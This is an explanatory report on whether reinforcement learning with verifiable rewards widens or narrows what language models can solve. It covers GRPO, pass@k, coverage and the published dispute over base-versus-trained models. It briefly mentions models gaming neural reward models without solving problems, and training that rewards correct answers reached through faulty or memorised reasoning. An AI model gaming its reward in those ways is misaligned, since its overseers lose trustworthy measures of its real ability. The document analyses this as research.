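# Does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards broaden or narrow what language models can do?

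## How the training works, and two meanings of "broader"

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on tasks whose answers a computer program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known numerical answer or programming exercises with a set of tests. The model attempts each task several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. Lambert and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tulu 3*. They adapted the usual way of training on human preferences, in which a second neural network (a reward model) scores each answer, by replacing the reward model with a checking function.

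Researchers disagree about how this training changes the range of what a model can do. Some hold that it teaches the model new methods. Others hold that it only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do, and that it may cause the model to lose some alternative methods. Another question is whether training on one kind of task helps or harms the model on others.

### The training loop

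A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each one at random from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually differ. For each problem, the model's success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt ends in the right answer.

In each training step, the model generates a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, for each prompt in a batch. A rollout normally contains a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers, followed by a final answer. A program called the verifier compares the final answer with the known one or runs the tests, and returns a reward of 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if not. In the standard set-up, the verifier does not check the reasoning. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly, and the changed model generates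 the next batch of rollouts.

The best-known run of this kind produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained directly from a pretrained model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Training lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The developers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because a model trained heavily against one tends to find ways to score well without solving the problem. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

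### From marks to an update

The algorithm in that run was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced a year earlier. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one and compares each rollout with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

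advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each incorrect one has −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The algorithm applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, raising the probability of tokens in correct rollouts and lowering it in incorrect ones. The advantage of a correct rollout is larger when fewer rollouts are correct. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

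Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too fast. Many versions of GRPO subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. The algorithm also stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion since the model generated the rollout. Yu and colleagues (2025) point out that this second limit leaves unlikely tokens less room to grow, in *DAPO*, which presents an open training system built around a modified GRPO. With the common limit of 20%, training stops raising a token's probability from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, but can raise one from 0.9 all the way to 1.

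If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The KL penalty may still pull the model back towards its reference copy, but the model learns nothing from the problem. The advantages are also 0 when all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent and give the probability of one as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the problem and G is the number of rollouts in the group. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups with eight rollouts are silent, as are 85% with sixteen and 53% with sixty-four. Across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a dataset with recorded success rates, they put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight.

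Yu and colleagues discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keep sampling until the batch is full of groups with both. Adding this step to the rest of their system raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%. The step reduces wasted computation but does not help with the hardest problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which proposes varying the group size, argues that with a fixed size, hard problems mostly get thrown out and training concentrates on those of middling difficulty.

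GRPO cannot directly reinforce a solution that never appears in a rollout, which is the mechanical reason to suspect that RLVR can only strengthen what a model already does. But training on other problems could still bring such a solution within reach, because an update on one problem changes parameters that the model uses on all of them. A technique strengthened on easier problems could raise the success rate on a hard one from practically zero to a level where correct solutions appear in rollouts and GRPO can reinforce them. Whether this happens, and how often, is an empirical question.

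### Learning from given solutions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate worked solutions that the trainer supplies. The algorithm raises the probability of each token in a solution, given the tokens before it. Shao and colleagues put SFT and reinforcement learning into one scheme, in which the methods differ in where the training text comes from and how much weight each text gets. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed collection and every solution has a weight of 1. In GRPO, the text comes from the current model and the weight is the advantage, which can be negative. Other methods fall in between. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, for example, the model generates solutions and is then trained to imitate only the correct ones.

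Distillation is SFT on solutions that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek-AI used it to pass R1's reasoning on to several smaller models. A distilled solution may contain a step that the smaller model would almost never have written, and training on it makes that step more likely. RLVR can reinforce the step only if the model first produces it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that distillation can extend what a model solves where RLVR did not. DeepSeek-AI argued in favor of RLVR that human-written solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking that a model may need, so imitating them could hold back its search for better strategies. Separate experiments compare the two methods on tasks outside the training set.

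Experiments often combine these methods, so the term "base model" can be ambiguous. In this report, it means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, which may already have had training beyond pretraining. Yue and colleagues, for example, started from pretrained models for mathematics and from instruction-tuned or distilled models for programming. A comparison with a distilled starting point measures only the effect of the later reinforcement learning, not what the model had already learned from its teacher.

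### Counting success over many attempts

The main instrument in the dispute is a score called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, pass@k is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred and 92% for 256. Published scores average pass@k over the problems in a benchmark. This average is ordinary accuracy when k = 1 and, when k is large, the model's coverage, which is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Many papers call coverage the reasoning boundary.

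Researchers do not know p and have to estimate it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper on the programming model Codex, set out the estimator that is now standard. They draw n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. With four samples, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs and three include the correct sample, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 1/4 straight into the first formula would give 0.44. That shortcut is too low on average, because it in effect allows the same failed sample to count twice.

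Because the score is an average over problems, accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. For example, on a test of two problems, a base model might solve the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time, then after training solve the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its pass@1 would rise from 15.5% to 45%, while its pass@256 would fall from 96% to 50%. The two models' curves cross when plotted against k, and the crossover is the value of k at which the base model pulls ahead.

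Coverage figures should be reported with the conditions of the test. Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred with one of their models, so a coverage score depends partly on how the tester drew the samples. It also depends on how easily a correct answer can be guessed. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1024 of about 64%. A suite of unit tests is much harder to pass by luck. A score of zero after 256 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of one in a thousand.

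### Coverage and transfer

A model could become broader by growing in coverage, which means that, given enough attempts, it solves problems it could not solve before. It could also become broader through transfer, which is the change in performance on kinds of tasks it did not train on. This change can be a gain or a loss.

A model can become broader in one sense but not the other. For example, suppose a hypothetical model trains on algebra problems. Before training, it solves 80 of 100 unseen algebra problems within 256 attempts each, and it repairs 40 of 100 faulty computer programs on the first try. In every case below, training raises its first-try accuracy in algebra from 30% to 60%.

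| Algebra problems covered (80 before) | Programs repaired on the first try (40 before) | What might lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 88 | Up to 47 | The model has picked up a method of substitution that it never used before, and a habit of checking each line that also exposes bugs. |
| Up to 88 | Down to 33 | It has the new method, but now reasons about programs as if they were equations and often never writes the corrected code. |
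| Down to 71 | Up to 47 | It applies one dependable method to all algebra and no longer solves nine problems that called for another. The checking habit still helps with programs. |
| Down to 71 | Down to 33 | It has settled on one method for algebra, and the short answers that earned rewards there make for incomplete repairs. |

First-try algebra scores alone could not distinguish these four models. A result in one of the two columns also doesn't determine the other, because coverage varies the number of attempts on one kind of task, while transfer varies the kind of task, usually with one attempt at each. Even a clear gain in transfer doesn't show whether coverage grew on the new task. The base model might have repaired all seven extra programs within 256 tries, in which case training only shifted probability toward repairs that were already available. Settling this would require a pass@256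 score on program repair.

Early papers contain results of both kinds. Shao and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on questions from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and it improved on every benchmark they tried, including ones it had not trained for. On GSM8K and MATH themselves, the model's majority-vote accuracy rose but pass@k did not. The run therefore showed positive transfer without growth in coverage, although the transfer was only to other mathematical benchmarks. The *Tulu 3* experiments covered a wider range of tasks. Lambert and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7, but its average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. They warned that gains on the training domains did not guarantee a higher overall average.

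For someone who asks once and takes the answer, the relevant measure is pass@1 on their own kind of task, rather than coverage or transfer. By that measure, the third model in the table is better than the base model at both algebra and program repair, despite its lost coverage. Coverage helps directly only when something can pick out the right attempt. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one sample, 77.5% when unit tests could choose among a hundred, and 44.5% when the choice was based on the model's own confidence. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) found the same split on a larger scale. Repeated sampling raised the share of software issues one model solved from 15.9% to 56% on a benchmark with automatic tests, but on tasks without such tests, majority votes and reward models stopped improving after several hundred samples.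 Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to probe the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical utility. Coverage also matters for further reinforcement learning, since a problem that the model never solves yields only groups of attempts with no training signal.

The dispute followed the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Its developers had proposed that unrestricted reinforcement learning could encourage "the emergence of novel reasoning capabilities". That April, Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts, as measured by pass@k, and concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. In June, Wen, Liu and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k counts right answers reached by faulty reasoning.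 They also cited another group's report of statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024.

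## Comparing base and trained models over many attempts

The main evidence that RLVR narrows coverage comes from an experiment on publicly released models. Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after RLVR. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at the same problems and counted how many it solved at least once. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the dispute since then has been about what pass@k measures.

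### Mathematics, code and images

For mathematics, the researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that had used GRPO to train these models on problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), rewarding only correct answers. The researchers also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with high scores on AIME.

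All models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples. Testers often give base models such examples because they otherwise tend to produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Leaving the examples out therefore put the base models at a disadvantage, if anything. Models made up to 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and Minerva, which includes many physics questions, and up to 1,024 on the AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 competitions.

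With one attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as k increased.

For programming, the researchers tested two trained models, Coder-R1 and DeepCoder-14B, on 279 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025. Coder-R1 is an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that was trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming exercises. DeepCoder-14B was trained from a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. For images, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on visual mathematics questions, excluding multiple-choice ones. The curves followed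 the same pattern in both fields.

The models in the paper have at most 32 billion parameters. In their conference talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same result for Magistral Medium, a stronger reasoning model from Mistral. They limited their conclusion to RLVR as the open-source community currently practices it, and suggested that larger scale, better exploration or interaction with tools might change the outcome.

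### Which problems each model solves

A trained model with a lower average could still solve some problems that the base model does not. Yue and colleagues therefore listed the problems that each model solved. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about fifty consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23, and its trained version, Coder-R1, solved 19 of those and one other.

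Some of these changes are probably chance. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If two models both had this success rate, there would be a 46% chance that one would solve the problem within 1,024 attempts and the other would not. But chance should produce gains about as often as losses, and eight of the nine changes in these lists were losses.

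The 7-billion-parameter model's average on Minerva rose after training because it solved more problems nearly every time. It had fewer problems that it solved 10% or 20% of the time, and more that it never solved. Later studies that follow individual problems through training find more movement in both directions than these two lists contain.

### The perplexity test

Yue and colleagues made a further claim, that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of the trained model. They tested it with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a response of T tokens,

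perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(token | problem and preceding tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Lower values mean more predictable text.

The researchers picked two AIME 2024 problems at random, had the Qwen2.5-7B base model and its trained version write 16 responses to each, and calculated the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range of the base model's own. The trained model was therefore writing text that was already likely under the base model, which is what sharpening would produce.

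Two problems are too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a rare but important step. Suppose the base model gives a probability of one in a million to one token in a 1,000-token response, at the point where the solution takes an unusual turn. The perplexity is only about 1.4% higher than if that token had been certain, yet the base model would take that turn about once in every million times it reached that point. The test is good evidence that the trained model's text is generally likely under the base model, but weak evidence that the base model could find the same solutions in a realistic number of attempts.

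### Changing the algorithm and the amount of training

Released models differ in their data and training methods, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own training. They took 2,821 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 of them and kept 821 for testing. MATH500 served as a test on a different set of problems. The GRPO run, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, gave these percentages:

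| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | MATH500: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

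Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Most of the gain in test accuracy therefore came before most of the loss in coverage, which suggests that stopping early would have avoided much of the loss.

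The researchers used the same set-up to compare six algorithms: GRPO, PPO, DAPO, RLOO, ReMax and Reinforce++. For each, they subtracted the trained model's score with one attempt (pass@1) from the base model's score with 256 attempts (pass@256), and called the difference the sampling efficiency gap. Across the six algorithms, the gap was 41.0 to 45.3 points on the Omni-MATH test problems and 21 to 23 points on MATH500.

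This gap shows how much more reliable a model could become, but checking whether coverage shrank requires comparing pass@256 before and after training. The six trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on the test problems, compared with 69.1% for the base model, and three of them scored slightly higher than it. On MATH500, all six scored slightly higher. Coverage therefore barely changed in these runs, and the larger loss appeared only when GRPO training continued.

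Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 raised coverage a little, but not to the base model's level, and the researchers were able to train for only 220 steps in this run. Adding a small KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, left pass@1 about the same but, surprisingly, made pass@128 much lower.

Coverage might also fall because the trained model's output is less random. RLVR usually lowers entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Lower entropy makes attempts more alike, so extra ones help less. To test this explanation, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023 this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

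Lower randomness is therefore only part of the explanation. But the control has a limitation, because entropy measures variation in wording as well as in method. Raising the temperature makes a model choose less likely words throughout a solution, but it may not bring back an approach that training has made very rare. Several mathematical accounts try to explain how training makes some approaches so rare.

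### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves. They took the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where a lucky guess would matter most. The base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 and did so for 23.

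Removing the AIME 2024 problems that a model could sometimes guess without any reasoning left 18 of 30. The base model still scored higher on these at large k. Among the hardest problems that each model solved, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, leaving aside one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing accounted for some successes but did not clearly favor the base model, though these numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

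Wen and colleagues applied a stricter test on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is estimated the same way as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. A model that reaches the right answer eight times in 1,024 attempts, always through bad reasoning, gets full credit on pass@1024 but none on CoT-Pass@1024.

There were too many solutions for people to read, so the researchers used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, to judge them. It checked each solution three times for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts. The researchers reported results under three rules, accepting a solution if it passed at least one, at least two, or all three checks.

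They compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on five mathematics benchmarks. The base model caught up with or overtook the trained model by ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model was clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 because the base model could also produce sound solutions given enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which the researchers attributed to the benchmark's physics questions and varied answer formats, since DAPO had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

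The judge can accept bad reasoning or reject good reasoning, and the two mistakes affect the comparison differently. Accepting bad reasoning helps the base model most, because it has more lucky answers, so this mistake cannot explain the trained model's lead. For example, if the base model guesses the right answer 50 times and the judge wrongly passes 5% of bad solutions, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets through, assuming each solution is judged once and the errors are independent.

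The judge could have produced this result by rejecting sound reasoning. A base model might have only one or two sound solutions to a hard problem, so a single wrong rejection could leave it with none, whereas a trained model with hundreds of right answers could still pass after many rejections. The judge is also instructed to count missing steps as errors, which may penalize a base model that writes short solutions. Judging each solution three times helps only if the verdicts are reasonably independent, and all three come from the same model with the same instructions. However, Wen and colleagues inspected cases where the base model had some right answers and the judge accepted none, and they agreed with the judge's objections.

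One of their examples is a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model reached the correct answer, 480, even though it assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point of its diagonals in the wrong place.

Other cases are harder to classify. Yue and colleagues present a base model response to an AIME question about the possessions of 900 residents as an example of correct reasoning. The response uses a valid formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other, and it gets the right answer of 73. A reader interested in the method might accept this, but a judge looking for calculation errors should reject it. The base model's coverage therefore depends partly on how strict the standard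 is.

The CoT-Pass@K results seriously weaken the case for a loss of coverage on AIME, where lucky correct answers are common at large k. They do not remove the loss on Minerva, where answers take more complicated forms. The earlier study found its 9-point gap there, and the stricter measure still showed no advantage for the trained model. But Minerva differs from the training problems in subject matter, so a loss there may reflect poor transfer to physics more than reduced coverage in mathematics.

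### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

The reward in RLVR depends only on the final answer, so it isn't obvious why the reasoning should improve. Wen and colleagues offer a theorem that addresses this. For a given problem, let p be the probability that the model writes a correct chain of thought, α the probability of a right answer after a correct chain, and β the probability of a right answer after an incorrect one. The key assumption is that α is greater than β, meaning that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does.

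The average reward is then

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected GRPO advantages in a large group of rollouts are

correct chain: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect chain: −p(α − β) / σ

The first is positive and the second is negative whenever α > β and 0 < p < 1. The update therefore makes correct chains more likely on average, even though the verifier never checks the chains themselves.

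For example, suppose the model reasons correctly 10% of the time, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and incorrect reasoning 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.27, and its standard deviation σ is about 0.44. Two thirds of the right answers come from incorrect reasoning. But incorrect reasoning earns less than the average reward, so its expected advantage is about −0.16, while that of correct reasoning is about +1.42.

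The assumption behind this result can fail. If the model has memorized the answer to a problem, it may write nonsense and still give the correct answer, while an actual attempt to solve the problem sometimes goes wrong. In that case β is greater than α, the signs reverse, and training reinforces the nonsense. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that biases and factual errors from pretraining could have this effect.

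The theorem also doesn't establish whether training widens coverage. It describes how the probability of correct reasoning changes on a training problem where some correct reasoning already occurs. This is compatible with pure sharpening, because a model can become more likely to reason correctly about problems it could already solve without solving any new ones. The paper notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about unseen problems either. The evidence for wider coverage has to come from the benchmark results.

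Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training to see how the model's reasoning changed along the way. Within the first 20 steps, the judge was already accepting more of the model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems. After about 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. Yet on a typical one of these questions, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. GRPO no longer gets a signal from such questions, so training on answers alone cannot correct the remaining errors in reasoning.

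A further experiment relied less on the judge. The researchers fine-tuned the original base model on solutions from different stages of RLVR, and solutions from later stages produced better AIME scores. Training on solutions from the finished DAPO model raised the base model's pass@1 to about the DAPO model's level. Later solutions produced better scores even when the judge had found errors in them, which suggests that the judge's criteria for correctness capture only part of what makes reasoning useful. However, the higher pass@1 could still reflect sharpening.

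### Programs, where guessing rarely works

Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in models trained on programming as in those trained on mathematics. Lucky passes are rare in programming, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole crossover.

Wen and colleagues found the opposite with other models. They compared the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was trained from it with RLVR. On most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, AceReason-Nemotron-7B was clearly ahead by ordinary pass@k, with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B, which came from the same distilled model, also stayed ahead of it on the latest of those versions. Skywork's advantage at large k came entirely from medium and hard problems, because it and the distilled model both solved nearly all the easy ones.

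These results conflict with the claim that a base model sets an upper limit on what RLVR can achieve. The two groups tested different trained models, so the earlier measurements could still be correct. Starting from a distilled model does not explain the disagreement, since DeepCoder-14B also began from one. Differences in training data and procedure may explain it, but neither paper tests this by changing one factor at a time.

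But in mathematics, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which also started from a distilled model, had no clear advantage over that model on AIME at large k, even when Wen and colleagues required correct reasoning. They suspect that distillation had already taught the model most of what RLVR with answer rewards could add in mathematics, whereas in coding, running programs still provided useful new feedback.

Wen and colleagues changed their argument as they added these results. In the first version of the paper, they called pass@k a flawed measure of reasoning, tested only mathematics, and said that RLVR improved correct reasoning at all values of k. In the version at the ICLR 2026 conference, they treat pass@k as reliable for programming and object to it mainly in mathematics, where guessing is easier. They also now claim that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model solves in both fields, provided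 the training is good enough, the benchmark is hard and free of leaked problems, and the measure is reliable. Otherwise, they say, researchers may see only more efficient sampling.

This claim is about what RLVR can do under favorable conditions, while the earlier study described what it did in a range of existing models, so both can be true. The programming results support the weaker conclusion that RLVR often reduces coverage but does not have to.

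### The format of the answer

A model can also fail by putting a correct answer in the wrong place. Mathematical benchmarks usually require the final answer in a typeset box so that a program can find it. A base model may solve the problem but not box the answer, or box several results along the way. RLVR teaches it to follow the required format, because the verifier gives no reward otherwise.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used a more lenient rule that accepts a response if any boxed expression in it matches the correct answer. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark they used. It also raised trained models' scores, especially on Minerva. They concluded that part of the improvement from short RLVR runs comes from better instruction following and clearer presentation of answers.

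Strict scoring of answer format affects the single-attempt gains more than the crossover. A base model that properly formats only one in five of its correct solutions loses most of its pass@1, but with 256 attempts it will probably format at least one correct solution properly. Stricter scoring therefore exaggerates the trained model's advantage at small k and understates the base model's coverage. This probably inflated the single-attempt gains in the earlier study somewhat, since its base models received no examples of the expected format.

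The crossover still appeared under the lenient rule. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for about 20 passes through the data and drew 256 samples per test problem. Training with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7% on OlympiadBench and from 80.9% to 72.4% on Minerva. GRPO also lowered it, for example from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500.

Accepting any boxed expression could favor the base model if it boxes several guesses in one response, because each would count as another attempt. But the losses here are similar in size to those Yue and colleagues found, and they occur on problems with varied answers. Format effects are a good reason to distrust a large jump in pass@1 as a measure of new reasoning ability, but they do not account for the loss at large k.

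### Random rewards and leaked problems

If a model improves when the reward doesn't indicate which answers are right, it cannot have learned the improvement from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *DeepSeekMath*), reported such a case. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), that paper was the first to show that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can become substantially more accurate when the rewards are random or incorrect.

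*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used three versions of this training. The first gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The second gave wrong answers 1 and right answers 0. The third took a majority vote among the model's own answers and, when the majority answer was wrong, rewarded attempts that matched it.

With random rewards, GRPO's basic update does not favor right answers on average. The advantages within a group always add up to zero, so when rewards are unrelated to the answers, each attempt's expected advantage is zero, and so is the expected update. A consistent gain must come from some other feature of the training.

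*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines how clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one update, affects training with random rewards. It argues that clipped updates mainly change the model's entropy in this setting. If lower entropy makes a model stick more closely to answers it already prefers, and those are often right, accuracy can rise without useful feedback. The paper also warns that low entropy can lead to poor solutions and does not replace an informative reward.

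*Reasoning or Memorization?* blames data contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems or their answers during pretraining. Training with almost any reward might then make the model recall those answers more reliably. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* builds on this idea by searching the model for layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. It treats questions as contaminated if the model got them wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the study sets out to explain, because better formatting or a more reliable method can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

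The contamination and clipping explanations can both be partly right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* treats its training data as clean because none of its datasets appears among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That list may be incomplete, and the model could still have trained on copies of the same problems from elsewhere on the web.

The gains from random rewards are strong evidence that some single-attempt gains on these models come from abilities or memories they already had, though correct rewards may still do more. These results also make it risky to generalize from Qwen models, which supplied most of the pairs of base and trained models in both the original study and the reply.

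Contamination can inflate large-k results because a base model may recall an answer in one of its thousand attempts and get credit for solving the problem. But its trained version starts with the same memorized answers, so contamination alone does not explain why the base model should score higher. RLVR would also have to make the model less likely to recall some of those answers. If it does, part of the measured loss in coverage is a loss of remembered answers, and the model may not have lost any method of solving problems.

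Memorization is a weaker explanation for some results. Yue and colleagues found the crossover in LLaMA-3.1-8B as well as in Qwen models, and their LiveCodeBench problems were recent enough to make memorized solutions less likely. AIME 2025 appeared after Qwen2.5's training cutoff, and Wen and colleagues found that the base model caught up there too by ordinary pass@k. But when they required correct reasoning as well, the trained model's lead was clearest on that test. Lucky answers therefore explain the base model's apparent coverage of AIME 2025 better than leaked answers do.

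## Mathematical accounts of why coverage shrinks

GRPO raises the probability of correct attempts and lowers that of incorrect ones, so it isn't obvious why a trained model would stop solving problems its base model could solve. A limit on what RLVR can add would explain why coverage doesn't grow, but not why it shrinks. The most promising explanations for the shrinkage concern how training on one problem changes the model's behavior on others.

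### The support argument

A model's support on a given problem is the set of responses it has any chance of writing. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLVR cannot take a model outside the support of its base model. The algorithm learns only from attempts that the model samples, so it never rewards a correct response that has zero probability. The trained model's pass@k therefore cannot end up above the base model's as the number of attempts grows without limit.

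The theorem has little direct bearing on real models. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every response is in its support. With unlimited attempts, both the base model and the trained model would solve every problem, and the theorem does not show which would solve more in any practical number of attempts.

The paper therefore replaces zero with a small threshold, such as one in 10,000. This version matches what happens in practice. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt of solving a problem and makes 160 attempts in training (eight rollouts in each of 20 passes through the data). The chance that it ever earns a reward on that problem is 0.016%.

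They also prove an upper bound on the probability that a solution starting below the threshold can reach after an update. The bound is never smaller than √(2δ), where δ is the allowed KL divergence from the base model. Even a small divergence of 0.01 gives a bound of at least 14%, so the result does not rule out a rare solution becoming common. To guarantee that the solution's probability stays below one in a thousand, the divergence would have to be under 0.0000005.

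A more basic limitation is that problems share parameters, so an update on one solution also changes the probability of others that the model did not sample. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give the approximate size of the effect for one small training step on solution 1:

change in log P(solution 2) ≈ learning rate × advantage of solution 1 × K

K is the dot product of the gradients of the two solutions' log-probabilities. It is positive if the parameter changes that make one solution more likely also make the other more likely, and negative if they make the other less likely.

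These changes add to the log-probability, so they multiply the probability. If each of 500 steps raised the log-probability of an unsampled solution by 0.02, its probability would grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A one-in-a-million solution would reach 2.2% and appear in about one in six groups of eight rollouts, where GRPO could reinforce it directly. The same number of equally large steps in the other direction would make a common solution practically disappear.

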